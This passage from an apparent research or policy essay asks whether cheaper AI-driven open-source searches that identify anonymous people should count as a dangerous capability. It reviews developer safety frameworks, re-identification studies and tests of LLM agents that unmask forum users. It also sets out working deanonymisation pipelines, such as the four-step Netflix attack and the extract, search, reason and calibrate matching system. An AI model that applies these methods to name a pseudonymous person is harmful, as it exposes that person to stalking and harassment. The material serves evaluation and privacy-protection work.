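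Ranking aggregation low makes sense for weapons, because someone with a well-organised file on a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and skill. But a stalker who has a person's name, employer and daily routine may need only a car. An evaluator who used the weapons tier to test search agents would give the lowest score to aggregation, the step that contributes most to harms like stalking.

### What other developers track

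Other developers also describe dangerous capabilities in terms of lower barriers. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies, finds an emerging consensus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. It describes the first two as risks where AI "could lower barriers".

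The main current policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Google's framework also covers Google DeepMind's models. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta presents its framework as a more rigorous version of its first one. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) adds a set of risks that developers agree to assess under the AI Act.

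| Policy | Risks covered | Harm that matters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Cyber, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, loss of control | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Existential threats or fundamental destabilisation of global systems |
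| Google | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Severe harm, with a lower level for "significant" risks |
| Meta | Cyber, chemical and biological, loss of control | Catastrophic outcomes |
| EU Code of Practice | Cyber, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, loss of control | Systemic risk as the AI Act defines it |

No row lists privacy or surveillance as its own category, so there is no published threshold that a test result could cross. Companies may still address them elsewhere. Anthropic, for instance, leaves concerns outside its policy to its usage rules and its research on societal impacts. EU rules offer the clearest basis for including them, because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers large-scale effects on fundamental rights, which include privacy under EU law. Under the code, developers should also look for systemic risks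 beyond the four it names.

Anthropic's thresholds account for access and cost in several ways. One covers models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons. Another covers models that replace scarce expertise, so that a well-funded team no longer has to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic measures that change against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI also uses a fixed baseline, set two years earlier.

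Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a cost limit. One way to meet the threshold is for models to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)". A model that did the work at fifty times the cost would not meet this test. Anthropic therefore treats affordability as part of the capability, and the same reasoning applies to a search agent. If naming an anonymous forum user cost $10,000 in computing, few stalkers could afford to use the agent, however accurate it was.

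Meta's earlier policy, the *Frontier AI Framework*, based its high and moderate thresholds on uplift, meaning how far a model helped someone towards a threat scenario. OpenAI drew on that document for its five criteria. In April 2026, Google added "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant risks that arise below its main thresholds, with proportionate safeguards. So far it has set them for weapons and for AI research and misalignment, and it says it may add others. The other developers could adopt similar levels, which would suit a capability that seriously harms individuals but is unlikely to kill thousands.

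### The case against counting cost

The main objection is that evaluators should count only what a model adds to the tools people already have. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this argument about openly downloadable models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They call the added danger marginal risk, and compare a model with existing technology such as web search. They start with a specific threat, establish the existing risk and defences, and look for evidence that the model makes things worse. They then assess how easily society could defend itself and identify the assumptions behind their assessment. They concluded that research at the time was too weak to establish the marginal risk of open models.

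The marginal risk argument is useful against demonstrations in which a model finds someone's address and the tester reports a new danger without checking whether a simple web search also finds it. Evaluators can still count cost, because marginal risk is a difference between two situations and can be measured in money, hours or number of victims as well as in facts learned. If existing tools find a person in five hours and a model does it in ten minutes, the margin is four hours and fifty minutes, which may or may not be enough to matter.

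Companies use the term "marginal risk" differently, to compare their own model with their rivals' models. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its systems add relatively less risk given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. Google reasons that if similarly capable models are available with few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". This may be true of one release, but it would be a poor way to score a capability. If three companies each released an agent that could unmask forum users, each could point to the other two and report almost no marginal risk, even though forum users would have lost most of the protection they had in 2021.

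OpenAI and Anthropic both limit how they use comparisons with rival models. OpenAI says it may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, but only if the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI announces it publicly, and its own safeguards stay stronger than the rival's. Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal oversight body, to approve any risk report in which marginal risk plays a major role. Both companies apply the comparison when they decide what to do about a dangerous model. Evaluators can likewise measure the capability against a fixed baseline date and report rival models separately.

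A broader objection is that nearly every useful tool reduces the time, effort or money needed to find things. Search engines did this, and so did spreadsheets, which can match two lists of names in seconds. Nobody ran a dangerous-capability evaluation on either, and both have helped far more people with their jobs than with stalking. By this reasoning, if any such reduction counts as a capability, evaluators will have to flag the next version of every office program.

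The fixed baseline answers part of this. Search engines and spreadsheets existed in 2021, so the baseline includes what a person could do with them, and only what the model saves beyond that counts. These tools also leave more work to the user than a model does. In the invented case of Marram, the anonymous forum user, a spreadsheet could have matched the runners with the orchestra, but only after somebody had read 900 posts, noticed which three details mattered, and thought of looking for a concert programme. The history of these tools also doesn't show that easier search is harmless. In 1989, the US Supreme Court saw a real loss of privacy in computerised criminal records.

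The objection is right, however, that the size of a saving does not show how much it matters. An evaluator needs a better measure than the ratio of old cost to new, because a large saving may change nobody's behaviour, while a small one may matter a great deal to someone who could not quite manage the search before.

### Pricing an attack stage by stage

In Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Mikel Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They condensed these into seven typical attack sequences and looked for the stages that have traditionally required the most time, skill or money. A model is more worrying if it makes one of those stages easy than if it speeds up a stage that was already easy. The early stages include reconnaissance, in which the attacker studies the target, often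 through public sources.

The same approach works for finding people, and it exposes a mistake that an overall impression of speed can hide. Take an invented investigator who needs five hours to name the owner of an anonymous account: three hours to read the posts, one to search public records, and one to check that the name is right. An agent reads and searches in ten minutes but makes so many errors that the investigator must still check each name. The saving is

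old time ÷ (agent's time + human time that remains) = 300 ÷ (10 + 60) ≈ 4.3.

If the agent could also check its own answers reliably within the ten minutes, the saving would be 300 ÷ 10, or thirtyfold. Most of that gain depends on the checking stage, but a test that measured only how fast the agent produces a name would show a thirtyfold saving even if the agent couldn't check its answers. A careless stalker might save the same hour by skipping the check, then act on a wrong name and harm a stranger.

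Price can also fall without any change in what the model can do. OpenAI generally exempts a model it has distilled (trained to imitate a larger model) from further safety measures if the larger model had not reached High. The exemption does not apply if OpenAI has reason to believe that the smaller model is significantly more capable. Suppose the smaller model finds people as well as the larger one at a tenth of the price. The lower price could matter under the "net new" criterion, but it matters under the exemption only if OpenAI regards cheapness as capability. An evaluator should repeat the cost calculation whenever the price changes, even if the accuracy results still hold.

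### Four questions about a fall in cost

A fall in cost is dangerous when it changes who can do harm, how many people they can harm, how soon, or how likely they are to be caught. Evaluators can draw a question about each of these changes from the existing thresholds. Together, the questions make a workable rule, though nobody has yet tested it against real cases of misuse.

An evaluator can ask whether the lower cost lets people do a task they lacked the skill for, which is the idea behind the biological threshold. The evaluator compares the model with a novice who has the older tools and plenty of time. If the novice would have finished the task in a weekend, the model is only a convenience, but if the novice would not have known which details to follow up, the lower cost has let in someone who lacked the skill.

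The evaluator should ask whether the lower cost makes mass use affordable. At the $50 an hour that Bankston and Soltani assumed for an FBI agent, five hours of investigation cost $250, so someone with $1,000 could investigate four people. At the $1 to $4 a profile that Lermen and colleagues paid, the same money covers between 250 and 1,000 attempts, although not all of them will succeed. The evaluator should also name someone who would want to investigate that many people. A former partner usually targets one person, while a blackmailer or someone running a harassment campaign may target everyone on a forum.

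One test is whether the cheaper method finishes the task while the result is still useful. If a threatened woman spends three nights in a hotel before she moves on, cutting a search from five days to ten minutes could let an attacker find her before she leaves. Price is a poor guide to speed, because an attacker can sometimes get faster results by hiring more people, and a cheap agent may be slow. Testers should record elapsed time as well as cost.

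Whether a fall in cost counts as a capability depends partly on whether it removes a step at which someone would have noticed the searcher. Liam Youens bought his information about Boyer from a company whose staff could have asked why he wanted it. A records clerk or a private investigator can also become suspicious. An AI agent may replace all of these people. If the agent runs on a developer's servers, the developer may notice instead, and OpenAI lists usage monitoring among its possible safeguards. The developer can't monitor a model that the searcher has downloaded, so the answer can differ between two equally capable models.

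A yes to any of the four questions is enough for the fall in cost to count as a capability, just as one of OpenAI's three alternatives is enough for "net new". The evaluator must support that yes with a measurement against the baseline, for a named kind of actor and a named harm, because a tester can imagine a scenario in which almost any saving matters. If all four answers are no, the saving does not count, however large it is. The developer considers the severity of the harm afterwards, when deciding what safeguards the capability calls for, because if severity came first, evaluators would measure only capabilities they already believed could kill thousands.

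### Three requests

The rule gives different results for three requests that an agent could meet using only public sources. The first is for a general fact, such as which American counties publish property sales online. The second is for the home address of a named person already listed on people-search sites. The third is for the name behind a pseudonymous account like Marram's.

| Question | General fact | Listed home address | Name behind an account |
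|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the unskilled? | No | No | Probably |
| Makes mass use affordable? | No | Barely | Yes, if enough names are right |
| Fits a window that matters? | Rarely | No | Sometimes |
| Removes a step where someone would notice? | No | Possibly | Sometimes |
| Counts as a capability? | No | Usually not | Yes, if tests confirm it |

General facts are easy to rule out, because a searcher needs each one only once and finding it faster saves a few minutes. General facts about pathogens or software flaws need more care, but they belong in the existing evaluations for weapons and cyberattacks.

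The case of the listed address is harder to decide because the harm can be extreme. The man who shot at Judge Timothy Corrigan's house had bought the address for less than $2. An agent that cost nothing would have saved him only that much, and anyone who can type a name and pay by card has the necessary skill. The payment leaves a record, so the answer to the fourth question might be yes for an agent that avoided paying, if the evaluator could show that anybody checks such records in time. A developer may still have good reason to make its model refuse these requests, but that would be a rule about how the company wants its product used and wouldn't require a finding that the model has made stalking easier.

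A small change in the facts can alter the result. Suppose the person has asked every people-search site to remove the listing, or shares a name with five others in the same town. Docusearch ran into the second problem with Amy Boyer. An agent that worked out the correct address from an old newsletter and a planning application would be providing something the sites do not sell. The evaluator should then treat the request like the one about the account.

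For the account, the existing alternative to an agent is a patient and fairly skilled investigator, and few people have access to one. Lermen and colleagues' figures suggest that an agent changes both the skill required and the number of people a searcher can target. Speed matters if the searcher wants to act while a quarrel is still going on. How much an agent helps with concealment depends on the forum. Anyone could already read Marram's posts without being seen, so on an open forum the agent adds little for a searcher who works alone. But a less skilled searcher no longer has to hire an investigator, who might have refused the job.

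Unlike the other two answers, the yes for the account depends on the agent's accuracy. An agent that names the right person once in fifty attempts, and sounds equally sure each time, has not made identification easy, because someone must still check its answers. The agent's success also depends on how much the account's owner has revealed. Marram mentioned a town, an instrument and a race, but a user who had mentioned only the town might have stayed anonymous among thousands of neighbours.

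## How scattered facts identify a person

Before choosing test cases, an evaluator can estimate how many people would fit a set of clues like Marram's. Researchers have studied this since the 1990s, mostly using hospital records, film ratings or phone locations with no names attached.

### Counting in bits

A bit is the amount of information that halves a group. Ten bits cut a group to about a thousandth of its size, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The United States has about 340 million people, so singling out one of them takes

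log₂(340,000,000) ≈ 28.3 bits.

Sex, date of birth and ZIP code can together be enough to identify someone in the United States. Sex gives about 1 bit of information. A lifespan of 78 years allows 365 × 78 = 28,470 possible dates of birth, which gives 14.8 bits. The country has about 33,000 ZIP codes, so knowing someone's gives about 15 bits. The total is 30.8 bits, or about 1.9 billion combinations, more than five for every person in the country. Cook calculates a total of 29.7 bits in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, which is still enough in theory.

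If people spread themselves evenly, one to a combination, these three facts would identify everybody. In practice they cluster, partly by chance. In *Simulating identification by zip code, sex, and birthdate*, Cook (2018) takes an average ZIP code of 9,330 people, who have 56,940 combinations of sex and birth date available to them. If birth dates fall at random, the chance that none of a resident's neighbours has the same combination is

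(1 − 1/56,940)^9,329 ≈ 0.85.

About 15% of residents therefore share a combination with another resident, for the same reason that two children in a school class often share a birthday.

Real populations are less evenly spread than this. Students crowd into a few ZIP codes and a few years of birth. Barth-Jones (2012) calculated in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* that, of the roughly 1,000 20-year-old men in one ZIP code near Harvard, only about 6% had a birth date that no one else in the group shared. People over 50 are much easier to single out. A tester who recruits only students will therefore make the task look harder than it is for most of the population.

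### How many people are unique

The best-known estimate comes from the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), which used 1990 census data. Sweeney reported that the combination of ZIP code, sex and date of birth was likely to be unique for 87% of Americans. The figure was 53% when the town replaced the ZIP code, and 18% when the county did.

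Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated Sweeney's calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle did not have enough detail about Sweeney's method to explain the gap, but Sweeney's counting rule probably accounts for much of it. Sweeney divided each ZIP code into age bands and counted everyone in a band as unique if the band held no more people than there were combinations of sex and birth date. For ages 19 to 24, the limit was 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380. A band of exactly 4,380 people counted as entirely unique, although only about 37% of them would be if birthdays were random.

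Golle allowed for shared birthdays. Among n people of the same sex and age in one ZIP code, the share who have a birthday to themselves is on average

(364/365)^(n−1).

This makes 63% the better figure, and it is still most of the population.

A small loss of detail can greatly reduce the number of people who can be uniquely identified. When Golle replaced the full date of birth with the month and year, the share of people who were unique fell from 63% to 4.2%, and with the year alone it fell to 0.2%. But people who are not unique may still have little protection. Sex, county and full date of birth make only 14.8% of Americans unique, yet they place 43.6% in a group of five or fewer, and an investigator can check five people by hand. A tester should therefore grade a case by how many people match the clues.

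### Film ratings and phone locations

Sweeney's three facts are useful because they appear in many official records. But in Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, Sweeney points out that any unique combination of facts can link a nameless dataset to a named one if the combination appears in both.

Netflix provided a test of this. In October 2006 it offered $1 million for a better way to recommend films, and published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers without their names. It told the public that even someone who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't find them reliably in the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed otherwise in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*. Their attack has four steps:

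1. Collect a few films that the target has seen, with rough ratings and dates. An office conversation or a public review page can supply them.
2. Score every record in the dataset by how well it fits. Each film has a weight of 1 ÷ log(number of subscribers who rated it), so a film with 100 ratings counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000.
3. Compare the best score with the second best. If the gap is no more than 1.5 standard deviations, report no match.
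4. Otherwise, accept the best record and read everything else that the subscriber rated.

"Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets" measured how much an attacker needs to know by giving a program a few movie ratings from individual records in the Netflix Prize dataset. Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of records, even with two of the eight wrong and the dates off by up to 14 days. Two ratings, with dates accurate to three days, were enough for 68%. Finding one record among 480,189 takes about 19 bits of information, and after two ratings the attacker needed only about three more bits, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely candidates. When the target's record was deleted, the program usually reported correctly that it was missing.

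They then tried matching Netflix records to real public reviews from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where many people post under their own names. The site's terms restrict automated collection, so they tested only a few dozen users. Two of them matched Netflix records, by margins of 28 and 15 standard deviations over the next-best record. They could not confirm the matches, but gaps that wide are very unlikely to be accidents.

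Movements are at least as distinctive. *No silver bullet* (Narayanan and Felten, 2014) describes a 2013 study of mobile-phone data by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues. Four random points in place and time singled out 95% of the location traces, and two singled out more than half. Two such points are likely to be a person's home and workplace. Making the data coarser barely made the traces harder to single out. De Montjoye's team measured only how distinctive the traces were and did not try to name anyone.

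### When the data are incomplete

A match can be wrong even if only one record fits, because most datasets leave people out. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) gives the example of an insurer that publishes 1,000 records from its 100,000 Californian customers. An employer finds one record that matches an employee's sex, birth date, ZIP code and breast cancer diagnosis. The insurer replies that the record could belong to any of the 99,000 customers left out of the dataset.

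Rocher and colleagues built a statistical model to work out how plausible that reply is. From the published sample, the model estimates how common each value is and how the values go together (breast cancer is rare in men, for instance). It then estimates p, the probability that a random person would fit the record. In a population of n people, the chance that nobody else fits is

(1 − p)^(n−1).

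If others do fit, the employer may still be right by luck. With two other people who fit, the chance is one in three.

They trained the model on 1% samples and tested it on 210 populations drawn from censuses and surveys. Among people it rated more than 95% likely to be unique, about 6.7% on average were not. They also estimated that 15 demographic facts would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. The insurer's excuse therefore works only when the record has few details, although the employer still has to know the 15 facts.

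### Unique, named and affordable

Reports that "99.98% of Americans" can be identified tend to merge three claims:

- The record is unique, meaning that no one else in the population fits it.
- A second source has the same facts with a name attached, and the person is in it.
- Somebody can afford to join the two sources and check the result.

The second claim often fails even when the first is true. Sweeney paid $20 for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which had names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. According to Barth-Jones, the list covered only about 55% of the city's residents. Whether the third claim holds depends on the price and contents of such lists. Barth-Jones cites a 2010 study by Kathleen Benitez and Bradley Malin, who estimated that each re-identification from voter lists would cost between $0 and $17,000.

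Sweeney later tested all three claims together on volunteers who had put their genetic data online. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that about 579 of the 1,130 profiles gave a ZIP code, sex and date of birth. Sweeney's team used voter rolls and other public records to name 241 of them, or 42%. The project that held the data confirmed that 97% of the names were correct, counting nicknames as matches. The 42% is well below Golle's 63%, as expected when the lists leave some people out.

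| Work | Unique? | Named source? | Joined and checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golle, census | 63% with three facts | Not tested | No |
| Sweeney, genetic profiles | Not measured separately | Voter rolls and public records | 241 named, 97% confirmed |
| Narayanan and Shmatikov, Netflix | 99% with eight ratings | IMDb, for some users | Two matches, unconfirmed |
| De Montjoye and colleagues, phones | 95% with four points | Not tested | No |
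| Rocher and colleagues, Massachusetts | 99.98% with 15 facts | Not tested | No |

### The dispute over real attacks

Critics of this research argue that it exaggerates the danger, and they often start with the case of William Weld, who collapsed at a graduation ceremony in May 1996 while governor of Massachusetts. Sweeney found his record in hospital data that the state had released without names, and matched it to the Cambridge voter list, where no other man had both his birth date and his ZIP code.

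Barth-Jones objects that the list was incomplete, so an unregistered man could have had the same birthday. About 174 men aged 50 lived in the ZIP code, which by Golle's formula gives Weld only a 62% chance of being unique. This is probably too low, because the list had already ruled out the other registered men. If 35% of the men were unregistered, which is Barth-Jones's figure for Cambridge adults, only about 61 could have been confused with Weld, and the chance that none of them shared his birthday is (364/365)^61, or 85%.

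His other, stronger objection is that few patients get as much news coverage as Weld did. Newspapers had reported when Weld entered hospital, which tests he had and when he left, and these details were enough to find his record without the voter list. Narayanan and Felten reply that a real attacker would use any available information, including news reports. An OSINT agent can read old newspapers too, so testers should include people with different amounts of public coverage and report the results separately for each group.

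The critics' broadest evidence is *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, in which El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) screened about 1,500 articles and found 14 real attacks. The attackers re-identified 26% of records on average, but the studies were small and the uncertainty range was 5% to 48%. The data's owner had removed identifying details to a recognised standard in only two cases. In one of them, a test for the US health department on about 15,000 patient records, a team with access to commercial data correctly identified two people, or 0.013%.

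The standard used in that test, from the American health-privacy law HIPAA, removes 18 kinds of detail, including every date except the year and most locations smaller than a state. Barth-Jones calculates that under this rule 7,299 other people would have had the same remaining details as Weld. The low success rate also fits Golle's finding that a year of birth, even with a full ZIP code, singles out almost nobody. A 2015 correction to the review disclosed that El Emam founded a company that sells de-identification services, but the counts do not depend on that.

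Narayanan and Felten's main reply is that the critics assume a weak attacker who uses only free public lists and wants to identify everyone. The critics leave out the spouse, neighbour or political rival who already knows something about the victim and wants only that person's record. Modern datasets also hold far more detail than a hospital table with a few columns. In the released Netflix data, the average subscriber had 213 dated ratings.

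The two sides also disagreed about insurance claims from 113,000 patients, released for a contest called the Heritage Health Prize. El Emam's team had estimated in *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* that a simulated attack could correctly re-identify 0.84% of the patients. The organisers hired Narayanan to try to break the protection, and he estimated that up to 12.5% could be re-identified. In *De-Identification*, El Emam and Arbuckle reply that the higher figure assumes an attacker who knows seven of a patient's diagnosis codes, and that Narayanan did not identify anyone by name. Few attackers would know seven codes, but a close relative might know several of the illnesses. Because each estimate depends on its assumptions, an evaluator who publishes a success rate should also say what the attacker knew at the start.

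The critics have the better evidence on tables that have been de-identified to a proper standard. But nobody removes dates and places from forum posts, and testers of OSINT agents will mostly work with such material, so the 0.013% figure does not apply. The 26% figure does not apply either, because it averages attacks on very different data by people with very different aims.

### The mosaic effect

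Besides attaching a name to a record, the Netflix attack exposed one subscriber's private ratings, which suggested political and religious views that did not appear in the same person's public IMDb reviews. IMDb had the public identity and Netflix had the revealing ratings, so only someone who joined the two sources could link those views to the person. This is the mosaic effect, in which separate and often harmless facts can support a sensitive conclusion when combined. The legal mosaic theory is based on the same observation.

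Suppose Marram, the invented forum user who writes about her gambling, lives in a town of 20,000 people, including the three runners and eight viola players on the two lists.

| Clue | How many fit | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the town | 1 in 17,000 Americans | 14.1 |
| Ran the marathon in the time she gave | 3 of 20,000 residents | 12.7 |
| Plays the viola in the orchestra | 8 of 20,000 residents | 11.3 |

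If running and playing the viola are unrelated, the clues add up to about 38 bits. Singling out one American takes 28.3, so nearly 10 bits are left over. The surplus measures how unlikely a coincidence is. By chance alone, the expected number of names on both lists is

3 × 8 ÷ 20,000 = 0.0012,

or about one in 830. When one name does appear on both, it is very probably hers, and with it comes the conclusion that a particular viola player has a gambling problem.

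That confidence depends on Marram being on both lists. If she missed the concert or ran under another surname, she will be on only one, and the agent should name nobody. A persistent agent may instead search programmes from 50 other orchestras of the same size, which raises the chance of finding some innocent runner in one of them to about 6%. Hobbies also depend on age and income, so they occur together more often than chance would suggest, which makes coincidences more common.

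A tester can use the surplus to grade cases. With the town alone, the agent is about 14 bits short, and the only correct response is to abstain. With the town and the marathon, three candidates remain, so a confident answer is a guess. With all three clues, a careful agent should succeed. The bit count does not measure whether the race results are online or how hard they are to find, so the tester has to set that separately. Lermen and colleagues add that difficulty depends on how likely the person is to be among the candidates. If few of the people being sought are among them, most of the names an agent offers will be wrong.

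### What still protected people

Released data become easier to re-identify over time. Narayanan, Huey and Felten (2015) explain in *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy* that methods improve and new datasets appear, while nobody can take back data already released. Many people also had the skills to re-identify data, at least for tables. Narayanan and Felten wrote in 2014 that most supposedly anonymous datasets could be re-identified with programming and basic statistics, and that the world had tens of millions of software developers.

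But these attacks needed facts arranged in matching columns. Sweeney could join two files because both had a column for date of birth, and the Netflix program compared ratings with ratings. Some attacks used ordinary writing, but only where a program could easily pick out the relevant facts. In 2006 researchers matched forum posts to film ratings by looking for film titles in the posts. El Emam and colleagues report that this re-identified 60% of the users who had mentioned at least eight films.

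When identifying facts were not already sorted into columns, someone had to read the text to find them. After the internet company AOL released the searches of about 657,000 users in 2006, New York Times journalists traced one of them, a woman who had searched for her own town and name, and confirmed her identity with her. Many other users had probably typed things just as revealing, but a newspaper had little reason to spend days on each. Marram had the same protection until language models could do this reading, because her 900 posts had no column for town or instrument.

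## What tests of AI agents have found

By 2023, language models could do much of the reading that had protected people like Marram by taking so much effort. For *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues collected 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They asked nine models to infer eight things about each Reddit user: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. The models could not search the web and did not have to name anyone.

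GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was right on its first guess 85.5% of the time and within three guesses 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (98%) and least accurate on income (63%). The researchers estimated that the models cost 1/100 as much as human readers and took 1/240 of the time.

The researchers produced the answer key themselves, spending about 112 hours reading the profiles. Unlike the models, they could see which forum each comment came from and, in difficult cases, use a search engine. They then scored the models on the 1,066 answers they felt at least fairly sure of. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4's answers matched those of careful human readers. If the readers misjudged someone's age, a correct answer from GPT-4 counted as wrong, so the test could not have shown a model doing better than people.

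Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes place names, ages, employers and similar details. GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%, because regional slang and passing remarks stayed in the text. In a separate simulation, a GPT-4 chatbot steered conversations with invented users to learn their home, age and sex, and guessed correctly 59% of the time. Drawing out details in conversation is not open-source search, so a test of OSINT agents should leave it out.

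Attributes like these reduce the number of candidates but rarely identify one person. To name someone, an agent must also notice the unusual details, such as a viola and a marathon, and connect them to a page with a name on it. In 2025 Yuntao Du and colleagues built a system of agents that extracted attributes with 85–92% accuracy, but Lermen and colleagues point out that someone still had to search LinkedIn manually to link the accounts to people.

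### Interviews with scientists

On 4 December 2025, Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 AI-conducted interviews about how people use AI at work, including 125 with scientists. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used a web-searching agent to look for the research that the scientists described.

Of the 125 transcripts, 24 mentioned at least one published work. The agent reported "very high" confidence in seven matches. Li checked those seven by hand and accepted six. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

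Finding a paper does not always identify the speaker, because most papers have several authors, although some of the six had described a thesis, which has only one. In the case that Li rejected, the agent had found related papers by much the same group, but the research itself was probably still under review. That scientist may become identifiable when the paper is published.

Some interviewees had criticised colleagues or admitted doubting their own technical skills. Li reported the problem to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested taking the transcripts down. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to publication, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified how the dataset's page described that consent, but had done nothing further by 8 January 2026.

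In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues tried their own agent on 33 of the scientists. It named 11. The researchers judged nine names to be right and rejected two because the transcripts contradicted them. They describe this as 50% more matches than Li found, but the success rate hardly changed, from 25% (6 of 24) in Li's test to 27% (9 of 33) in theirs. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) also confirmed six matches, found with an agent built on Google's Gemini, but could not tell whether they were the same six as Li's.

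The agreement between the three teams gives some support to the method, but each team judged its own matches. Only Anthropic and the scientists could confirm which names are right.

### Naming Hacker News users

Lermen and colleagues used Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, for a larger test with known answers. They chose 338 users who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, summarised each account, removed names, handles and web addresses, and gave the agent the summary. They drew two smaller groups from Reddit.

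| People sought | Total | Right name | Wrong name | No name | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | 67% | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit users discussing careers | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 25% | 90% |
| Interviewed scientists | 33 | 9 | 2 | 22 | 27% | 82% |

(The published Hacker News counts add up to 337, one short of the total.) Recall depended heavily on what people had written. Many of the career posts made only general remarks about software jobs, and the agent named nobody for most of those users, which is the right response to so little evidence.

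The 67% probably overstates the risk to people who try to stay anonymous. Someone who links an account to a LinkedIn page has little reason to hide an employer or a home town, and the summaries kept institutions, interests and the names of colleagues. The researchers acknowledge this bias but expect the rate of wrong guesses to apply better to other people, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrong more often about them. Their results leave some doubt about this, because 5 of the 18 names the agent gave for Reddit academics were wrong, although the group is very small.

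The researchers think the agent's advantage over a skilled investigator is lower cost rather than greater skill. Each profile cost $1 to $4, and all of these web searches together cost less than $2,000. However, the researchers report no measurements for human investigators, so the hours they say a person would need are an estimate.

### Matching against a fixed list

When testing a web agent, it is hard to separate the model's contribution from the search engine's, so Lermen and colleagues built a second system that searches a fixed list of candidates. They searched for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, again without direct identifiers. This search starts with a known person and looks for their account, the reverse of naming an account, and represents a stalker who knows the victim and wants to read what the victim writes under another name.

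The system works in four stages:

1. Extract: a model reads each account's posts and condenses them into a short description of the person.
2. Search: software turns each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then keeps the candidates closest to the target.
3. Reason: a model compares the shortlisted candidates with the target and picks the best match, or none.
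4. Calibrate: the system attaches a confidence score to each match and reports only those above a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer names but makes fewer mistakes.

The Netflix attack used much the same stages, except for the first. To measure what the language models added, the researchers adapted that attack to LinkedIn, representing each person by yes-or-no entries for 332 attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages.

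| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages, little reasoning | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| All four stages, more reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, nearly all of the gain came from the model comparing the shortlisted candidates. The embeddings usually placed the right account near the top of the list but could not reliably distinguish it from similar ones. Extra reasoning helped only when the threshold was strict, which suits a searcher who must avoid accusing the wrong person.

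The rise from 0.1% to 45.1% is measured against an older program that was never meant for this kind of text. A patient human reader would have done better than 0.1%, though perhaps not for all 987 people. The paper's analysis of how the number of candidates affects recall gives a lower figure, 33.0%, for the same pool and precision. An evaluator who cites the result should give both figures.

That analysis found that recall falls slowly as the list grows. At 90% precision it was 68.3% among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000. The researchers fitted a line to these and other measurements:

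recall (%) ≈ 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates).

Each tenfold increase in candidates therefore lowers the result by about nine percentage points. For a million candidates, the formula gives 98.35 − 8.88 × 6 ≈ 45%. This figure is for 90% precision, so its resemblance to the 45.1% in the table is a coincidence. A similar projection from a separate Reddit experiment gives about 35%, though the researchers warn that this figure has large margins of error. Nobody has run either test on a million accounts, and both projections assume that everyone being sought is on the list.

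In the Reddit experiments, people who had written more were easier to match. In one, the researchers tried to match users' comments in a general film forum with their comments in more specialised ones, using only their opinions of films. Overall recall was 2.8% at 99% precision and 8.5% at 90%. Recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. In another experiment, the researchers split each user's history into two periods a year apart and used everything the person had revealed. The system matched about a third of users at 99% precision, from a pool of 10,000.

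### Film ratings, search logs and chats

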